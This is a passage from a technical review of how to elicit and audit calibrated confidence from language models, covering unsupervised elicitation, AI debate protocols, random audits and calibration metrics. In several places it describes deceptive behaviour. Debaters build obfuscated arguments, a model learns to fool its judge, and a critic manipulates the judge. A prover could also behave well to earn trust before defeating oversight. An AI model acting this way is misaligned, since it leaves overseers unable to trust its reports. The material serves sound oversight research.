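The first term penalizes pairs that don't add up to 1. Without the second, the probe could output 0.5 every time. But the second term also harms calibration. A coherent pair of 0.7 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.09, while 1 and 0 have a loss of zero, so training pushes a probability of 0.7 toward 1 even when 0.7 is correct. The loss also stays the same if the probe swaps true and false throughout.

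Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a whole set of labels that fit together. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), scores a set by

α × Σ log P(label i | claim i and all the other labels) − number of contradictions

where P comes from a base model that sees the other labelled claims as examples, and α sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction might be two different answers to one question that both have the label "true". The search works as follows:

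1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds more likely in view of the existing ones.
3. If this causes a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the new label if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the label only occasionally, and more rarely as the search goes on.

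The algorithm can revisit earlier labels, so poor initial labels do limited damage. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the final labels. The table shows how accurately Llama models judge solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, judge answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and identify which of two responses people prefer.

| Source of labels | Mathematics | Misconceptions | Preferences |
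|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| Answer key (one person's judgement for preferences) | 78.1% | 92.0% | 65.5% |

ICM nearly matched training on the answer key. The researchers found this so suspicious that one of them replicated it with separate code and another model. They also used a version of ICM to train a reward model for a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant. This assistant scored about the same on average as one trained on human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

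The method can elicit only concepts that are already natural to the model. When Wen and colleagues secretly defined good poems as those that mention the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account that fits this result, in which such methods favour whatever the pretrained model already assigns high probability. They therefore succeed when that model closely approximates the process that produced the data.

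These figures measure accuracy, and the scoring formula is unlikely to produce good calibration. Suppose a model can't tell 100 claims apart, and 70 of them are true. The labels are easiest to predict from one another if all 100 are "true", so labeling every claim "true" gets the best score unless it creates a contradiction. A model trained on those labels would learn a confidence near 1 in each claim instead of 0.7.

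### When something else is easier to find than truth

Many features besides truth satisfy the negation rule. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) showed that contrast-consistent search can label statements by whether a character in the prompt agrees with them. The method first removes the most obvious difference between the two versions of each statement, the word "Yes" or "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent difference need not reflect what the model knows.

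In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran harder tests on Llama models. In place of ICM, they used a method that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate. They also tested contrast-consistent search and several other probes, and found none of the methods reliable.

On mathematics problems, adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points, while extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

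The unsupervised methods also did poorly on imbalanced data. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, none of these methods separated safe from malicious commands with an area under the ROC curve above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, a much easier task, reached 0.87 with the larger model. Reasoning traces are often imbalanced in the same way, since most steps are correct.

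The test that came closest to measuring calibration mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer and so should get middling scores. The methods' scores were about as confident for the value judgements as for the mathematics, even when the methods ranked the mathematics solutions well.

### Coherent and false

A model's confidences can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. A model that gives 0.99 to "221 is prime" and 0.01 to "221 has a divisor between 2 and 220" passes every check in this section, though 221 is 13 × 17. Twenty unrelated claims can be true or false in more than a million combinations, all of them consistent but only one correct. Logical links between claims rule out some of the wrong combinations, but rarely all of them.

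Popular opinion is an especially difficult case because language models learn from text that people wrote, and a coherence check can't distinguish a model that estimates what people believe from one that estimates what is true. Suppose a model gives each claim a probability equal to the share of people who would call it true. If 65% of people believe that humans use only a tenth of their brains and the rest deny it, the claim gets 0.65 and its negation gets 0.35. Nobody with consistent beliefs accepts "A and B" but rejects A, so a conjunction never gets a higher probability than either of its parts. As long as each person's beliefs are consistent, the shares obey all the laws of probability.

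Rewarding true answers wherever people can check them doesn't solve this. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness (saying what is true) from honesty (saying what one believes). Developers can't observe a model's beliefs directly, so they can't reward honesty itself. A model that predicts what its checkers will conclude gets full reward wherever they are right, but it also repeats their mistakes.

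Coherence is much more useful when we already know whether some of the claims are true. Once a calculator has confirmed that 13 × 17 = 221, the only coherent probability for "221 is prime" is 0.

### Truth as a hidden variable

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training data that separates what people say from what is true. Their planned model, the Predictor, would receive a statement and return the probability that it is true. Direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of executed programs would enter the data as facts, and almost everything else as a record that somebody said it. For example, the data would include as a fact that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, but would not include the claim itself as a fact.

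For each claim, the Predictor would also have a hidden variable for whether the claim is true, and would use it to help explain why the person made the claim. Suppose a claim starts at a probability of 0.5, and a source would make it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. When the source makes the claim, the claim's probability rises to 0.75. A second, independent source of the same kind raises it to 0.9, but a source that only copied the first adds nothing. If people repeat a myth equally often whether or not it is true, their repeating it is no evidence for it. The Predictor could then expect 65% of people to believe the myth about the brain and still give the myth itself a probability near zero.

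The design's version of reasoning steps is a set of statements that bear on a question, such as the lines of a proof sketch. A component called the Explainer would suggest the statements, and the Predictor would give each one a probability. The system would average its answer over several such sets.

The hardest part is making the hidden variable mean "true" instead of "widely accepted". The method that estimated judges' error rates from their agreement also treated truth as a hidden variable, and when judges shared a mistake, it counted their agreement on a falsehood as agreement on a truth. Bengio and colleagues argue that a real fact explains more than an opinion does, because it accounts for measurements, proofs and statements by many people in many languages at once. This is plausible for chemistry, where measurements are plentiful, but less so for the cause of a server crash, where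 the only evidence may be a few engineers' opinions.

The researchers offer this argument as informal support for an assumption that still needs testing. They suggest checking whether the Predictor answers differently when asked whether a claim is true and whether somebody would say it, and whether its answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. Their accuracy results apply only with enough data and computation. They specify what sorting text into facts and records must achieve, but don't give a complete algorithm for it. The paper reports no trained Predictor, and the research page of LawZero, the organisation developing the proposal, reported none in late November 2026.

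*Truth in Contrast* (2026) applies a simpler form of the idea to the probabilities that a language model gives to text. Let L₁ be the probability of a claim's wording after a description of factual statements, and L₀ its probability after a description of non-factual ones. If π is the share of claims that are true, then

probability that the claim is true = πL₁ / (πL₁ + (1 − π)L₀)

An unusual wording lowers L₁ and L₀ by a similar factor, which cancels, so this would remove one of the main faults of raw token probabilities. But a popular myth may also be more likely after a description of factual statements. The result also depends on π, the share of claims that are true. If L₁ is three times L₀, the claim gets a confidence of 0.75 when half of all claims are true and 0.96 when 90% are.

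## Having a second model challenge the probabilities in a debate

A second model could argue against the first, with a person judging, to look for mistakes that consistency checks miss. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models this way in 2018 and called it debate. The debaters narrow their dispute to one small claim the judge can check, so the judge doesn't have to read the whole argument. For this to work, the challenger has to find the faulty claim.

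### Arguments with no visible fault

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) had people debate physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even when both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

Suppose an argument depends on ten independent subclaims, each with a 0.95 probability of being true. The chance that all ten are true is only about 60%, but no single subclaim looks suspect. A challenger who picks one at random will pick a true one 95% of the time, and a judge who sees only that subclaim will then side with the argument.

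Barnes and Christiano also show how to build such an argument for any false claim F. They pick a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of the two is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. Splitting each statement again in a similar way gives four statements, then eight. After five rounds there are 32 statements, each 97% likely to be true, but the probability that all are true is zero.

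Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano only partly wrote out two honest physics arguments, with around 30 claims each. The largest disagreement over any final subclaim was between about 100% and 96%. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a subclaim, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

### The prover and the estimator

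Prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in June 2025, doesn't require the challenger to find the fault. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a corrected version, which works as follows:

1. One model, the prover, states whether the main claim is true. The other, the estimator, gives the claim a probability.
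2. The prover states whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. Together these imply a new probability for the claim.
4. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong. This becomes the current claim, and the process repeats from step 2.
5. In the last round, a person judges the current claim.

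In each round, the prover earns on average

weight × direction × (new probability − old probability)

The direction is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". In the last round, the person's verdict, 1 or 0, replaces the new probability. The prover also gets an opening reward that increases with the probability the estimator gave to the prover's answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The weights grow each round so that exposing a wrong probability late makes up for earlier losses.

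Suppose that a subclaim has a 0.7 chance of being true, as far as either model can tell. In the last round, the prover can earn 0.2 on average by answering "too high" if the estimator reports 0.9, or "too low" if it reports 0.5. If the estimator reports 0.7, neither answer earns anything on average. The estimator's expected loss is therefore |p − q|, where p is the real chance and q is the reported one. Unlike an ordinary absolute-error score, this makes honesty optimal, because the prover has to choose a direction before anybody knows the outcome.

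### Two rounds about a server crash

Suppose the main claim is that a cache is causing a server to crash. The prover offers three clues: the crashes began when engineers installed the cache, they stop when the cache is off, and the cache appears in the error log. The main claim counts as true if at least two clues are true. The prover knows that all three are. The weights are 0.44 for the opening payment, 0.67 for the first round and 1 for the second.

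The estimator starts by giving the main claim a probability of 0.4, and the prover replies "too low". If the estimator then gives all three clues a probability of 1, the claim's new probability is also 1 and the prover earns 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.40.

The estimator can prevent this reward by lowering the probabilities of the clues as well. It can state a 60% chance that exactly two of the three are false, without favouring any pair. Each clue then has a probability of 0.6, and the claim still has 0.4. But in the second round the prover picks the error log and answers "too low" again. An engineer reads the log and finds that the clue is true, so the prover receives a reward of 1 − 0.6 = 0.40.

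| Estimator's probabilities | Opening payment | First round | Second round | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1, clues 1 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Claim 0.4, clues 1 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Claim 0.4, clues 0.6 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

The estimator loses least by being honest from the start.

Suppose a dishonest prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator can give 0 to the claim and 0.9 to each subclaim. These probabilities are consistent because the estimator states that exactly one subclaim is false. If the prover picks a subclaim and answers "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. In the original form of debate, the challenger would have to name the false subclaim.

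### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has two parts. An honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does, provided it knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable argument. Here d is the number of rounds before the person judges, and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. For the three clues, ρ is 1.5, which gives the 0.44 in the table.

The second part covers every prover, honest or not. For each one there is an estimator that limits its average earnings to this same amount multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small margin. With ρ = 1.5 and d = 1, a prover that is right 70% of the time would earn about 0.31. If nearly all questions have stable arguments that the prover can find, then the prover answers nearly all of them correctly at equilibrium. (The equilibrium is one in which the prover commits to a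 strategy first and the estimator responds to it.)

The guarantee applies to the prover's answers. It does not bound the calibration error of the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims, though the rewards encourage the estimator to make them accurate.

The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Its procedure for constructing one needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it. The bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. The factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

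The guarantee also requires the two models to have similar knowledge. A reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) asked what happens if only the prover knows where the flaw is, and Irving replied that the guarantee does not hold for a stronger or very different prover. Another reader asked about judges with a systematic bias. With such a judge, the estimator would do best by predicting the biased verdict, and the prover could choose subclaims on which the judge's verdicts contradict each other. Irving called this "a big issue".

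### Stable arguments and independent evidence

An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims lead to an error of at most ρ × ε in the conclusion's implied probability. When a conclusion needs ten true subclaims, ρ is 10, because lowering each subclaim's probability from 1 to 0.95 can lower the conclusion's probability by as much as 0.5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of all studies find effective. The claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are.

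A low ρ matters because training on debates of d rounds takes on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. With three rounds, that is roughly 64 debates for the drug and 1,000 for the ten subclaims.

This is a problem for long reasoning traces. If a trace has 4,096 steps and all of them must be right, the prover can keep splitting it in half until it reaches a single step, which takes 12 splits. Each split has a ρ of 2, so the number of debates is about 2¹², or 4,096. The guarantee is then no better than for picking steps at random.

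In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving described a way to make arguments stable by supporting each basic claim with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. If each of 25 pieces is wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong about once in six million cases. They acknowledged that someone must have a reason to believe the evidence is independent, and asked whether a human judge could tell whether it is.

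*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an essay from 2026, works out what happens when errors are correlated. Suppose all 25 pieces of evidence rest on one assumption, which is wrong 10% of the time. Each piece is still wrong 10% of the time, so checking them one by one reveals nothing unusual, but the majority is now wrong equally often, however many pieces there are. Even if the correlation between errors is only 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces. The essay suggests estimating this correlation from past debates with the same prover. That might work for ordinary shared errors, but a prover could defeat it by behaving well until it had a good record.

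The 2026 revision drops the majority-vote theorem and fixes the main theorem, which had an error because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. The new definition doesn't require estimator errors to be independent. But it assumes that the prover has subclaims that settle the question, and shared faults in the evidence can make that false. For example, engineers might have installed the cache in an update that also changed a driver. If turning the cache off reverses the whole update, the first two clues are true even if the driver is to blame.

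### Does this solve the obfuscation problem?

Barnes doesn't think so. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she praised the formal work but wrote that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the paper's title was "a bit misleading" and that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. She also pointed out that stability rules out arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. (Under the corrected definition, such arguments qualify only with a high ρ.)

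The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the estimator can defeat them by giving low probabilities to many subclaims, and the protocol rejects the claim. Barnes replied that it was always possible to reject every argument that might be obfuscated. For her, the problem was to accept the honest ones among them, which the protocol can't do. Irving agreed with her that the question needs experiments, including more debates between people.

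Barnes sees two possible solutions. Honest debaters may usually be able to find a short, stable argument, and she thinks those in her experiments might have done so by using more independent evidence. Alternatively, a better protocol might recognize when the debaters would be able to find a flaw if there was one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which proposes a newer protocol, describes prover-estimator debate as a solution for problems with sufficiently stable decompositions.

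### Models as debaters

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models that debated each other overestimated their chances of winning. In each round, both sides stated their chance of winning the debate. Since only one side can win, the average should be 50%, but it was 72.9% in the opening round and rose to 83.3% by the closing one. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or more.

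Confidence also rose when models debated copies of themselves, from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the researchers told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence rose from 50% to 57.1%. A consistent reasoner should avoid such predictable drift. The effect may be smaller for an estimator because it has no answer of its own to defend, but it is still trying to beat an opponent.

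In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran the first test of the prover-estimator protocol with trained models. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters debated questions about passages several thousand words long, and larger language models replaced the human judge. After up to 100 rounds of training, the 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy still hovered around 60%, and its Brier score varied widely without steadily improving. The prover barely changed, and its average reward was mostly negative. The larger models did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout.

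Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. They blame a structural mismatch between the payments and the way models learn, but they also list small models and shallow debates among the likely causes. Small models and shallow debates seem the more likely explanation, because even training the estimator directly on labels for the subclaims, which the protocol is supposed to make unnecessary, did not reliably improve its calibration. The experiment also included no deliberately obfuscated arguments.

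A simpler kind of debate has had more success. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton) describes experiments at Google DeepMind in which one model solved competition mathematics problems, a second criticized the solution, and a third judged whether it was correct. Without the critic, the first model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy rose and then fell. With the critic, accuracy rose higher and stayed there, closing about 45% of the gap to training with known answers.

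The critic learned to manipulate the judge too, by writing in capital letters and calling flaws catastrophic and irrefutable. Accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs that didn't limit the length of its criticism. Neither debater stated probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate improves calibration.

For reasoning steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a version that needs no training. After one model writes an argument, both models read it step by step and answer whether each claim seems true. Researchers then compare the token probabilities of their answers. A large gap would mean at least one model is wrong about that step. A small gap would be weaker evidence that both are right, since different models often make the same mistakes.

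## Checking a random sample of claims and measuring calibration from it

Checking a claim against the truth can expose a mistake that two models share, which comparing the models can't do. Careful checks, or audits, take a lot of work, but a small random sample can be enough, because the precision of an estimate depends on the number of audits and hardly at all on the number of claims. If 80% of a model's claims are true, 400 random audits estimate that share with a standard error of 2 percentage points, whether the model made ten thousand claims or ten million.

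### Scoring a random few

Random audits also work as a training reward. Suppose that each claim has a 1% chance of an audit, that an audited claim gets its Brier loss, and that every other claim gets zero. If the model believes a claim with probability p and reports q, its expected loss is

0.01 × [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)]

This is still smallest at q = p. Lehmann notes that any proper scoring rule stays proper when multiplied by a fixed chance of evaluation. For example, people forecasting whether ten studies will replicate have a reason to be honest as long as somebody might repeat one of them.

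Checking only a sample of claims makes the measurement noisy. If the right confidence is 0.7 and the model reports 0.8, its expected loss on an audited claim is only 0.01 higher than if it had reported 0.7. On a single claim, that difference has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The expected difference therefore reaches two standard errors only after about 340 audits, which takes about 34,000 claims at a 1% audit rate.

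Auditors may check doubtful claims more often, but this can reward overconfidence. Suppose they check 50% of the claims below 0.9 and 5% of the rest. A model that believes a claim with probability 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 if it reports 0.8. If it reports 0.9, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.17, or less than 0.01, so it learns to overstate its confidence.

Dividing each audited loss by that claim's chance of being audited corrects this. The expected losses become 0.16 and 0.17, so honest reporting again has the lower expected loss. But a false claim at 0.9 now adds a loss of 0.81/0.05 = 16.2 whenever it is audited, which makes training much noisier.

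### When confidence pays without a check

The guarantee also depends on how unaudited claims are scored. Suppose a claim stated with confidence q scores 2aq − q² if audited, where a is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and scores q if unaudited. Training could have roughly this effect if unaudited claims were scored by a judge that gives higher scores to confident writing. With a 10% audit rate, the model maximizes its expected score by always stating a confidence of 1. Even with a 90% rate, it does so by adding about 0.06 to its real confidence.

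Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, prove that this payment makes honesty optimal only if the auditors check everything. They study a teacher who lets students grade their own home exams and can retest only some of the students. The teacher wants each grade to match the student's ability, so a student who reports a higher grade must receive a higher grade even without a retest.

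If a retest reveals a student's ability exactly, a simple scheme with a cutoff works. If the cutoff is 0.6, for example, everyone who reports 0.6 or less gets 0.6 and no retest. A student who reports a higher number r gets r, but faces a retest with probability (r − 0.6)/r and gets 0 if the retest shows that the report was false. A weak student who claims 0.9 faces a retest a third of the time and expects 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6, the same as for an honest report. Meir and colleagues prove that no scheme with the same guarantees can use fewer retests than this family of schemes without inflating grades more. With the scores of American college applicants, retesting 20% of the students keeps average inflation below 5% of the grade.

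Checking a claim is less conclusive. The result is 1 or 0, and neither proves that a confidence of 0.7 was dishonest. Meir and colleagues handle such noisy checks with a scheme that audits a claim with probability q. In the terms used here, an unaudited claim earns 0.25 + q, and an audited one earns 1.25 if it is true and −0.75 if it is false. The expected reward is then

0.25 + p² − (q − p)²

If a model's confidence in a claim is 0.7, its expected reward is 0.74 for reporting 0.7 and 0.70 for reporting 0.9. But this scheme audits 90% of the claims reported at 0.9, and most claims in a reasoning trace have high confidence. A variant audits a tenth as often, but gives a reward of −79.75 for an audited claim that is true and −99.75 for one that is false. Those swings in reward would make training very difficult.

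Someone training a model doesn't have the teacher's problem, because the reward doesn't have to equal the model's ability. Giving a fixed reward for each unaudited claim is simpler and needs far fewer checks. Both approaches assume that the checks are right on average, because an auditor's mistakes, like a judge's, change which reported confidence earns the highest expected reward.

### An audit in five steps

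The same random sample can measure calibration, provided the auditors work in the right order:

1. *Fix the claims.* Split the traces, drop the repeats, decide whether each probability concerns truth or validity, and save the confidences before anyone checks a claim.
2. *Draw the sample at random,* and record each claim's chance of selection.
3. *Label the claims without seeing the confidences.* An auditor who sees 0.95 may look less hard for a mistake. Auditors need the premises of a claim, but not the model's opinion of it. A second auditor should label some of the same claims to show how often people disagree.
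4. *Compute the Brier score, the ECE and the discrimination.* If the chances of selection differed, give each claim a weight of one divided by its chance.
5. *Give an interval for each score,* treating the claims from one trace as a group.

Weighting the samples can change the accuracy estimate a lot. Suppose a model gives 0.95 confidence to 9,000 claims and 0.6 to 1,000, and auditors check 100 of each. They find 90 true claims in the first sample and 50 in the second. The plain average is 70%, but weighting each sample by its group's share of the 10,000 claims gives an estimate of 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%.

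*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* tested how best to divide audits between confidence levels by simulating audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a large set of multiple-choice questions. The model answered 80.5% of the questions correctly. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every confidence group got the same number of audits, and 2.46 when larger groups got proportionally more. A simple random sample would have an error of about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence with proportional allocation needs roughly a fifth fewer labels for the same error. This works even when the confidences are miscalibrated, because the method uses them only to sort the answers into groups.

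Proportional sampling is best for estimating overall accuracy, but it can leave very few checked claims at rare confidence levels. If only 2% of claims have a confidence below 0.5, a sample of 500 will contain about ten of them. Anyone interested in those claims should audit extra ones and apply the sampling weights.

Auditors will fail to judge some claims. Dropping these, as ProcessBench did with disputed solutions, removes the hardest cases. Reporting accuracy as a range is more honest. If auditors can judge 90 of 100 claims and find 72 of those 90 true, the accuracy of all 100 lies between 72% and 82%, before allowing for sampling error.

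### How many claims to check

The standard error formula for a share of successful continuations also applies to a share of true claims. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting a standard error beside every score. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 audited claims, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The number of true claims could easily be between 72 and 88, so an auditor who finds 75 has no good reason to call the model overconfident. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 1,600 claims.

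The precision of a discrimination estimate depends mostly on how many claims of the rarer kind, true or false, are in the sample. With 80 true claims and 20 false ones, an area under the ROC curve of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05 by a common approximation, so the real value could be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.85.

These figures assume independent claims, and claims from one trace often fail together. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the usual correction, the design effect, which multiplies the variance by

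1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of claims per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. Ten claims per trace with a correlation of 0.3 multiply the variance by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 100 claims are then worth only 27 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 4 points to 7.7.

The correction can be large. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), models answered 120 prompts 20 times each. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error tripled after accounting for the correlation between questions about the same passage. Reducing it to its uncorrected value would take nine times as many passages.

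Checking only one claim per trace avoids the problem but wastes the auditor's reading time. Suppose an auditor takes 20 minutes to understand a trace and 2 more to judge each claim. The table shows what the auditor can do in 2,200 minutes if the correlation is 0.3.

| Claims per trace | Traces read | Claims judged | Equivalent independent claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 73 | 367 | 167 |
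| 10 | 55 | 550 | 149 |
| 20 | 37 | 733 | 109 |

Five claims per trace is about right here. The number of traces also matters for estimating the standard error. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that the usual method for grouped data needs about 50 groups and gives standard errors that are too small with fewer. An audit of 100 claims from ten traces would therefore be imprecise, and its estimated standard error would probably be too small.

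Comparing two methods of eliciting confidence takes fewer audits if both methods rate the same claims. The auditor can then take the difference between their Brier scores on each claim, which cancels some of the variation caused by hard claims. When the two scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference compared with rating separate samples. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half.) Two models that write their own traces make different claims, so their scores can only be paired by question.

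### The flaws of ECE

A perfectly calibrated model can fail an audit that relies on expected calibration error (ECE) if the sample is small. Suppose the model gives 100 claims confidences near 0.8, and the auditors sort the claims into ten groups of ten. By chance, each group's accuracy will differ from its confidence by about 0.10 on average. ECE averages the sizes of these differences, so the positive and negative ones don't cancel, and it comes out near 0.10 instead of 0. With 1,000 claims in ten groups it would be about 0.03, and with 10,000 about 0.01.

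More groups make this worse. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows, for a version of ECE with squared gaps, that the bias becomes negligible in large samples when the groups are few relative to the claims. For the squared version there is also a simple correction, which subtracts the expected noise from each group's squared gap:

(accuracy − confidence)² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy)/(n − 1)

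If 9 of 10 claims given 0.8 confidence are true, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.01. The estimated sampling noise is also 0.01, so subtracting it gives a corrected estimate of 0. If 8 of 10 are true, the gap is 0 and the corrected estimate is −0.018. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that corrected estimates can be slightly negative, and that tests based on the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often.

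Wide groups, by contrast, can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose half the claims in a group have a confidence of 0.81 and are true 91% of the time, while the other half have 0.89 and are true 79% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so ECE is 0, although confidence is off by 0.10 in each half. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes both this problem and the sampling error within groups.

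The choice of groups can therefore change a published result. When Zhao measured confidence at the eighth step against the final answer, ECE was 0.312 with equal-width groups and 0.357 with equal-size groups. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) found that going from 5 to 50 equal-width groups changed ECE by up to 0.02 on synthetic data. A change of that size could reverse the ranking of two well-calibrated models.

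Even an exact ECE can mislead, because a model can get a perfect 0 by giving every claim the same confidence, equal to the overall share of true claims. For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor never use ECE to choose between methods, though they report it for their judge. The Brier score reveals this problem. In the opening example of ten claims, stating 0.6 every time cut the ECE from 0.15 to 0 but worsened the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.24.

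The Brier score is also a plain average over claims, so it needs no groups, a small sample doesn't bias it, and Miller's methods give its standard error directly. It should be the basis for choosing the better model, while the accuracy at each confidence level, with intervals, shows which levels need correcting.

### Adding machine labels to the audits

A judge model can label every claim but makes mistakes, and auditors can measure those mistakes on a small sample. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the estimate as

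machine average + average of (true label − machine label) over the audited claims

Suppose a model assigns 0.9 confidence to a large number of claims. A judge labels 10,000 of them and marks 86% as true, so the model looks slightly overconfident. Auditors and the judge then both label another 200 claims chosen at random. The judge marks 24 false claims as true and 6 true claims as false. The average correction is (6 − 24)/200 = −0.09, which lowers the estimate of true claims to 77% and raises the estimated overconfidence from 4 points to 13.

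The squared standard error is the variance of the machine labels divided by 10,000, plus the variance of the corrections divided by 200. The second term is much larger, so labelling more claims by machine would hardly reduce the error. A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the machine labels by a number λ so that the estimate relies less on a poor judge. The best λ here is about 0.63.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
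|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 86% | 0.3 points |
| 200 audits alone | 77% | 3.0 points |
| Judge, corrected with its two error rates | 77% | 4.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 77% | 2.7 points |
| Tuned version | 77% | 2.5 points |

Using the judge alone gives by far the smallest standard error, but the estimate is nine points off. The third row, like the surrogate rule, divides by one minus the sum of the error rates. It does worse than ignoring the judge because this judge passes more than half of the false claims. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than this older correction, and that for yes-or-no labels the tuned version is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

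The savings in the example are modest. The judge agrees with the auditors 85% of the time, and untuned prediction-powered inference makes an estimate from 200 audits about as precise as one from 245 audits without the judge. If the judge agreed 95% of the time, passing 8 false claims and rejecting 2 true ones, the estimate would be as precise as one from nearly 680 audits.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* found that a judge rarely saves human labels with the older correction. Even under favourable assumptions, it did so in only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and judged model on text questions, and in none on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it as the judge would have required four times as many human labels as auditing directly. GPT-5.5 was usually right, and a judge can reach high accuracy on such a model by accepting nearly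 every answer. Prediction-powered inference would have wasted fewer labels, but it can't extract information that the judge's verdicts don't contain.

The method works for any score that is an average over claims. For the Brier score, the correction is the average difference between the score with the true label and the score with the machine label. In the example, the judge's labels give 0.122 and the correction adds 0.072, for a Brier score of 0.194. The method doesn't directly apply to questions about whole traces, such as how many contain no error, if the auditors have labelled only scattered claims. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reformulates the problem to handle a similar mismatch in search engines, where people label documents but the score belongs to a query.

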